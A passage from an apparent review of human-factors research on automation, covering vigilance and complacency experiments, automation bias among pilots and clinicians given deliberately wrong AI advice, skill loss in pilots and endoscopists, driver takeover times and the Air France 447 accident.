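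Observers may miss more signals without becoming any less able to see them. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose that at the start of a watch, an observer reports 84 per cent of real signals and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of other events. Her sensitivity is 2 and her criterion is 0. An hour later, she reports 69 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 7 per cent of other events. Her sensitivity is still 2, but her criterion has risen to 0.5. She misses nearly twice as many signals because she now wants more evidence before reporting one.

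*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in a substantial number of studies, observers reported fewer signals over time without becoming less able to detect them. That ability seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. The review suggests that observers may be learning how rare the signals are. If so, some missed signals result from a reasonable response to the odds, and telling people to try harder won't help much.

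People are more likely to miss a rare target even when they are not on a long watch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target object. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Monitoring a machine that handles most signals itself differs from watching a dial for signals. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how people monitor such a machine, using 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Each person manually kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges and corrected most of their faults. When the software missed a fault, the person had to notice it and press a key within ten seconds.

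Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in each block, which was 14 for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, the number caught alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Average reliability was about 72 per cent in both halves, so they differed only in whether reliability stayed constant.

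The people whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. The people whose software was steady caught far fewer, and in a later review Parasuraman and Manzey put their rate at about a third. Their rate did not differ significantly whether the steady software caught 14 faults or nine. The researchers switched the software off for the final 20 minutes, and the people who had used steady software improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

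Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. They also found that people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however the software behaved. The poor detection in these experiments therefore came from dividing attention among several tasks.

The participants also had some reason to neglect the gauges. The researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, though they added that the software was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Failures were also far more frequent than any airline would accept, since even the better software missed two faults every ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by using a single failure in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks often missed it, especially when it came late in the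 session.

Experienced professionals are affected too. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft, then had it miss one. Fewer controllers noticed that conflict than when they worked without the tool.

### Missed events and wrong advice

Research on automation bias concerns software that advises people. Automation bias means following the software's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the software didn't report, and commission errors, in which they carry out a wrong instruction from the software.

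In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and both groups had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those with only the gauges responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

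A report from the same research programme, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worth having depends partly on how often it fails. If the aid raised performance by two percentage points (an invented figure) on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by 38 on the events it missed, it would improve performance overall as long as it missed fewer than one event in 20. This calculation treats all events as equally serious, but some events in a cockpit are more serious than others.

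In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied how professional pilots responded to several events, including a false engine-fire warning. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although the pilots had said in interviews that they wouldn't do so because of such an alert. Some also remembered seeing other signs of trouble that weren't there. These false memories should worry accident investigators, who often depend on what a crew recalls.

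Some people follow bad advice because they don't look at the evidence that would show it is wrong, or look at only part of it. Others see the evidence and explain it away, and still others look directly at a contradictory reading without registering it. Requiring operators to look at the instruments would help only the first group.

### Clinicians with correct and incorrect AI advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

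| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good. When the advice was bad, the most experienced readers did better than the others but still got more than half the cases wrong. In Mosier's research, however, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events their automation failed to report.

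The same problem arises when doctors use conversational AI for diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The group whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 85 per cent on average, while the group given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. The training evidently didn't make doctors immune to flawed advice. But the trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the training helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none.

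Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

These experiments measure how doctors react to bad advice more than how well they monitor software over months of use. An attentive doctor can become suspicious when half the cases contain an error, but she has few chances to do so on a ward where the software is wrong once a fortnight. Also, the doctors in Qazi's trial diagnosed cases on paper, so they could not see whether a patient looked too well for the diagnosis.

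### The "competence shadow"

Safety engineers, who list what could go wrong with a system before anyone uses it, have also begun to use AI. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that a list of hazards drafted by AI narrows what an engineer goes on to think of. The paper presents a mathematical model but no experiment of its own.

The model gives an engineer working alone an 85 per cent chance of finding any given hazard and the AI a 65 per cent chance. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, four things reduce her chance of finding what it left out. She thinks within the AI's categories (which multiplies her chance by 0.8), spends most of her time checking what is already on the list (0.3), drops some of her own ideas because the AI didn't have them (0.7), and gets less time because managers expect the AI to save some (0.6). Together:

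share found = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

In the model, the engineer and the AI together find 68 per cent of the hazards, while the engineer alone finds 85 per cent. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find about 90 per cent.

The results depend heavily on these multipliers, which Siddique acknowledges nobody has measured in safety engineering. Having the engineer go first looks better largely because Siddique assumes that it removes the first two effects. Siddique also says that time pressure would affect the engineer's initial list, but the formula for this arrangement omits it. If pressure from managers cut her chance of finding a hazard by even 15 per cent, the total would fall to about 81 per cent, below what she would have found unaided. Siddique also makes an arithmetic error in saying that the AI must find at least 74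 per cent of hazards before reviewing its list is as good as working alone. The paper's formula gives about 84 per cent.

One trial has compared the two orders of work, though its subjects were 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases (Selin Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, and those with ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI scored 90 per cent by itself, so clinicians risked little by relying on it. Siddique's model would predict a larger effect with a weaker AI, but this has not yet been tested.

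The model's most useful idea is that missing items are harder to catch than wrong ones. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT identified. Errors that frequent will keep a reviewer alert, but if a hazard is missing from the list, she has no entry to correct.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that people mistake for an explanation. Investigators might write that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, when their only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the failure. The label doesn't identify any process that someone could measure. No evidence could count against it, because any crew that missed something was complacent by definition. Dekker and Hollnagel made similar criticisms of other popular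 terms, including loss of situation awareness.

NASA's coding manual for incident reports, as quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition is hard to apply because an investigator would have to establish what the crew assumed, whether the assumption was justified and whether the crew felt self-satisfied.

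In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts, arguing that researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to predict it. They treated complacency as a consequence of trusting automation too much. Their case rests on evidence such as eye movements. Metzger and Parasuraman tracked where the controllers in their study looked and linked missed conflicts to fewer looks at the radar display, which is an observation about the controllers' behaviour rather than a new name for the miss.

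The objection applies more strongly to the 1992 experiment, because the researchers recorded which faults people caught, not how often they looked, and attributed the misses to complacency. But they also predicted beforehand that people would miss more faults when the system's reliability was steady than when it varied, and the results could have contradicted this. They couldn't have made that prediction if "complacency" were only a name for the misses.

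Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already proposed a stricter test for complacency in 2000. Under their test, an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than the system's real failure rate warrants. If a device fails once in 10,000 hours, somebody who looked at it every minute would be neglecting things that go wrong every day. An operator who checks on a sensible schedule will still miss some failures, so a miss alone doesn't prove she was complacent.

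In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did fairly well at measuring complacency before an error occurred. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed its faults. For each fault, they knew which readings a student had to look up to verify the diagnosis, so they could count how many she skipped. Students generally checked too little, and those who later accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked less than the others, so the measure helped to predict the error.

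The concept holds up against the criticism in experiments like this one, but much less well in accident reports. Investigators seldom know how often a crew should have checked an instrument or how often they did, and without those two figures, calling the crew "complacent" only blames them. Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to look at the work itself is more useful there. *The ironies of human factors* describes anaesthetic teams who rearranged the screen of a new monitor before every heart-bypass operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. If such a team missed a change, investigators would learn more about the reason from studying that screen than from judging the team's attitude.

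### Countermeasures

Varying the software's reliability had a large effect in the laboratory, but it is hard to apply in practice. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. They might also do all the work themselves and check the computer as well. She gave this explanation for an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse.

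Handing the task back to the operator from time to time is more practical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people who took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session caught more failures afterwards. This is close to the period of manual control that Bainbridge recommended. Airports raise the number of signals without making any equipment less reliable. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that it was a test. This works because a false weapon in an image harms nobody, whereas a false engine fire warning might.

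Experiencing failures in training also helps. In the life-support experiment, students who encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly afterwards than students who had only been warned. They still didn't check everything they needed to.

Designers can force people to think before they see the answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first or by delaying the software's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. On a busy ward, people soon click through a step they dislike, just as operators fill in the log without reading it.

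Holding people accountable for the result has a mixed record. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so an airline can't do much with this finding. Adding a second person doesn't reliably help either, since two-person crews in these simulations missed about as much as individuals.

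Explaining a system's advice is a popular remedy, but it has done little to help people catch bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent correctly. Predictions from a sound AI model raised accuracy by about three percentage points, or four when clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points, or nine with the images. The biased model's images sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, but most clinicians were still misled.

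Showing operators the software's uncertainty has better support, at least in aviation. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This helps only if the displayed confidence matches the aid's accuracy, and software can't show uncertainty about a fault it has no means of detecting. For example, a level transmitter stuck at 3.0 metres gives the controller a steady, plausible reading. To catch that fault, the operator needs a second instrument that measures the tank's level in a different way.

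## Do operators lose the skills they stop using?

An operator who notices that the software has failed may have to take over its task. When people doubt that she can, they often say that automation has "deskilled" her, but the word covers several different changes. A nurse who once set infusions by counting drops may get worse at it after ten years of using pumps. A younger nurse who trained with pumps may never have learned to do it. Nursing schools may also drop the subject, so eventually nobody on the ward can teach her.

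Each change needs its own evidence. To show that a practised skill has faded, researchers have to test the same people without the automation before and after a period of using it, and compare them with colleagues who kept practising. To show that newcomers fail to acquire a skill, they have to train some beginners with the aid and some without, then test everyone without it. To show that a profession has stopped teaching a skill, they can check its syllabuses and licensing rules. Few studies of safety-critical work fully meet these standards.

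### Pilots without their automation

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. Airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time, but automation does much of the work.

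Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew parts of a route on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two said they ever practised this last way of flying.

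The pilots were a little rusty at hand-flying. When they arrived at the airport on basic instruments, they missed seven of 48 assigned speeds and five of 48 altitudes, compared with four and one on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

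The pilots did much worse when they navigated by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. None of them had kept practicing this. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they then lost their place in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

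The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings for faulty instruments. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

This looks like the pattern from 1971, but the pilots took the test only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done twenty years earlier. A false airspeed is also hard for anyone to diagnose. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling readings did no better than the others. This suggests either that the training was too narrow, as Casner and colleagues suspect, or that forgetting wasn't the main problem.

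About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their thinking skills by mentally following what the automation does. That is plausible, but the study measured mind-wandering and errors on the same day in the simulator, and weaker pilots may be more prone to both.

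Other researchers have found clearer losses in hand control. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared pilots with different amounts of practice. A European airline rostered 57 of its pilots for the study, nearly all chosen at random, so that confident volunteers wouldn't skew the results. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers 16.6. After the autopilot failed, both groups had to follow the radio beam to the runway by hand. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed outside the limits for a licensing test.

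The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, so practice may not explain the whole difference. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than anything else, and the long-haul pilots did worse. This points to recent practice more than to age or rank, though the two fleets still flew different aircraft.

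Haslbeck's findings differ from Casner's partly because the two teams used different thresholds for a course error. Casner's team counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's counted one as soon as the needle passed the first dot, so a pilot could fail Haslbeck's test and pass Casner's on the same approach. Hand control probably does become less precise with disuse, but for most pilots it remains usable. The loss of thinking skills may be the bigger worry, although the evidence that automation eroded them is weaker.

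### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. AI tools draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The date of the examination then determined whether doctors used the tool, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in the three months before the installation and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and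 in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The fall coincided with the introduction of AI and with other changes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The heavier workload may have made doctors hurry. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they did, and no similar centre without AI for comparison.

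The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest, and it may simply have returned to normal there after an unusually good three months.

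With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the tool arrived. Earlier randomised trials suggested that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI had already made doctors worse at working without it. But the low rate with AI could also mean that something other than lost skill, such as haste or a change in patients, lowered detection both with and without AI.

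Three months is also a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less focused and motivated when they worked without AI. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it ought to reverse once the AI is removed.

In a Norwegian trial that tested roughly this, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

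| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group in Norway did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding estimate in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible.

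The Norwegian study is not a direct replication of the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest growths, which may be what the Polish doctors were missing, since their detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall. Finally, AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians even while it was on, so they may have taken little notice of it and never come to depend on it.

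In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and that doctors who were already good improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that, in the same data, doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients without AI and 0.7 per cent with it. They suggested that the tool might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

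Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 cancers, averaging two centimetres across, and that a doctor hardly needs AI to see one that large. The two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. This defence is reasonable, but unmeasured differences could equally have produced the reassuring result.

### Skills that newcomers never learn

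The less experienced Norwegians show no clear gain from AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 per cent, up from 31.9, but the increase disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the examinations, because three of the doctors did very few in the last phase. Doctors at this stage would also normally improve over the average of 17 months between the first phase and the last. Without a group who trained without AI, nobody can tell whether these doctors learned less than they should have.

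*Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a review, raises the concern that trainees may come to depend on AI to spot subtle changes and never learn to see them unaided, but it does not show that this happens. The better experiments come from outside safety-critical work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practice sessions in mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot and some without. Students with the chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems, then scored 17 per cent lower than the others in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The results may not carry over to colonoscopy, which is very different from school mathematics, but the design suits the question and a teaching hospital could copy it.

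Changes in what a profession teaches are easier to document, and they can happen without any individual getting worse at anything. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement for celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made it look obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. In aviation, Haslbeck and colleagues report that the required hours of manual training tend to shrink with each new type of aircraft. In *Maintaining basic skills while managing change*, Captain David McKenney, who helped lead a US working group on cockpit automation, writes that skills pilots once thought of as typical are now called "basic or reversionary".

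### Braverman and Zuboff

Sociologists often use "deskilling" to mean that a job demands less skill, regardless of what the worker can still do. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the best-known account of deskilling, Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution. With a conventional lathe, a machinist reads the drawing, decides on the cuts and makes them. With a numerically controlled lathe, a programmer in an office decides on the cuts, and a lower-paid worker loads the metal and watches the machine. The machinist may be as skilled as before, but the employer no longer needs most of his skills.

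Shoshana Zuboff studied several workplaces that were installing computers, including paper mills, for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Mill operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now sat in control rooms reading figures, which many at first distrusted. She found that the new work could demand more thought than the old, because operators had to infer from numbers what was happening in equipment they couldn't see. She called this ability "intellective" skill. Whether operators developed it depended largely on whether managers gave them the information and the authority to use it.

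Braverman could reply that the new skill may go to fewer people, as lathe programming did. Zuboff's mills show that it can also go to the people who did the old job, so the technology itself does not force the outcome he described. Neither tested anyone's ability. Braverman relied on history and other people's studies, and Zuboff on interviews and observation.

Casner's simulator results complicate Zuboff's finding. The pilots did worst at tracking their position and working out what comes next, which are already abstract skills. The mill computers supplied figures and left the operators to interpret them, whereas a flight management computer also does much of the interpreting. Years of handling pulp had also helped Zuboff's operators make sense of the figures. Bainbridge had predicted that later generations of operators would lack this experience.

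### Keeping a skill in use

Aviation regulators mostly encourage manual flying rather than require it. In January 2013 the FAA issued an alert urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and EASA published similar advice that year. In November 2022 the FAA issued fuller guidance, a non-binding advisory circular on managing the flight path, which advises airlines to include manual flying in their policies and training. The usual minimum for recent experience, three take-offs and landings in 90 days, doesn't specify how much of the flight a pilot should fly by hand, and the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study would have met it easily.

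The kind of manual flying also matters. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, so they handled the controls while following the computer's guidance. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. It wouldn't exercise navigation either. Hand-flying also adds work for both pilots, so when passengers are on board, airlines tend to allow it in good weather and light traffic, when it is safest but least like an emergency.

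Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend extra training for long-haul crews, or letting them fly some short-haul routes so that they land more often. Their results support this, as do earlier ones by Ebbatson, who found that flying in the preceding weeks mattered more than total career hours. But these studies compared pilots who happened to practise different amounts. A stronger test would change the policy for some crews and not others, then compare both groups in the simulator a year later. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process even for assessing airline pilots' manual skills.

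Simulators can present failures that nobody would create in a real aircraft. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise full stalls, hand-flown arrivals and flight with unreliable airspeed, the fault that began the loss of Air France flight 447. This training covers some of what Casner's pilots did badly. But an earlier study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots dealt well with emergencies presented as they were in training, and less well when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Cheaper practice may be enough for the thinking skills, since a pilot can rehearse a navigation procedure on a desktop computer.

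For doctors, the equivalent is to schedule some work without the aid. The Polish centres were already doing this, because their tool switched off automatically on certain days. If AI caused the fall in detection, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. Reviews such as *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommend teaching doctors about AI's limits and typical errors, which may help them judge its advice but gives them no practice in finding adenomas.

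Not every skill is worth this effort. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who asks whether the loss matters. Few doctors could examine a heart without a stethoscope, and patients are no worse off. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answers that AI differs from such tools because its performance can drift as the world changes, so people have to keep supervising it. Doctors who can't find adenomas on their own will struggle to notice when the software starts missing them.

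Unaided days still let a hospital measure whether its doctors' own detection rate is falling, but it would need many of them. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change. For a single doctor with 100 unaided examinations a year, an apparent fall from 28 to 22 per cent could easily be chance, so a hospital could detect a decline across its staff long before it could detect one in any individual doctor.

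## What happens when software fails or hands control back?

An operator whose automation fails in the middle of a task has to notice the failure and then work out what the process has been doing, unlike a doctor who knows before she starts that her detection tool is switched off for the day. People who have only been watching an automatic system usually do both more slowly and less well than people who were controlling the process themselves, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Lost skill explains part of it, but even an operator in good practice starts with an out-of-date understanding of the process.

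A takeover, the passage of control from software back to a person, has four steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do and does it. She succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until damage

Suppose the level transmitter on the chemical tank sticks at 3.0 metres while the real level climbs two centimetres a minute, so that it will reach the four-metre limit in 50 minutes. If the operator first hears of a problem after 35 minutes, when a colleague walks past the tank and mentions that it looks full, she has 15 left. She spends eight of them establishing whether the colleague or the screen is right, three choosing between opening the valve and cutting the inflow, and two doing it. She finishes with only two minutes to spare because most of the 50 minutes had passed before she had any sign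 of the failure.

The steps don't always come in this order. People often act before they understand, and a wrong action can shorten the time they have left.

### Slower decisions after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people solve car-navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The study used five levels of automation, from no help to the program making the decision itself. Then the program failed, and people had to decide unaided. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on. People could still report the facts in front of them but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people watching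 the program instead of working out the problem themselves. Keeping people involved in the decision reduced these effects.

The experiment found that people made decisions more slowly, but it didn't measure accidents, and choosing a route is very different from handling an emergency. In Endsley and Kaber's later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a faster task and faced several automation failures. While the automation worked, it helped them most when it carried out the actions for them. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.

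### How long does a driver need?

Researchers have measured takeover most often in automated driving. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres in that time. The averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds.

Urgency explains part of this spread, since drivers react faster when they are about to hit something. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the experimenters gave little warning. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer, and drivers who had already been through one takeover in the same experiment were quicker. On real roads, a driver may go months without a takeover request, and so may respond more slowly than these practised drivers did.

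Most studies of drivers taking over from automation measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or takes the wheel, which doesn't show whether the driver has understood the traffic. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and designers have to plan for those drivers. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over with no emergency and no deadline, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At motorway speed the slowest would have travelled more than 850 metres in that time, but might have taken over sooner if it had been urgent.

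The United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, except in an emergency. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, but some drivers need longer. The driver also gets this time only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. When software fails without issuing a request, takeover time can't be measured because there is no request to measure it from.

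### Air France 447: control returns without an explanation

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had just left to rest. The co-pilot flying the plane from the right seat had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half as many as the co-pilot monitoring him from the left. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened next in its 2012 final report, using flight recorders recovered after 23 months on the seabed.

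Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. On this flight, ice crystals probably blocked them. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to a mode called alternate law. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses lift. In normal law, software stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but this form of alternate law lacks that protection.

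| Time | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects with an alarm; displayed speed soon falls from about 275 knots to 60 | Right-seat pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | Fault messages appear in quick succession | Left-seat pilot says "we've lost the speeds", reads out messages, then asks his colleague to descend |
| 2:10:36 | Left-hand speed is correct again, at 223 knots; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | Right-seat pilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
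| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | Right-seat pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | Nose-up inputs continue; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 2:11:42 | Aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute; stall warning stops | Captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea | |

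The flight ended four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault lasted about a minute at most, but by the time it cleared, the aircraft was already slow, high and stalling.

The crew noticed the failure at once but never completed the next step. Several computers had rejected the speed readings, but the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of flight control law, with no message that the speeds disagreed. It did show a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

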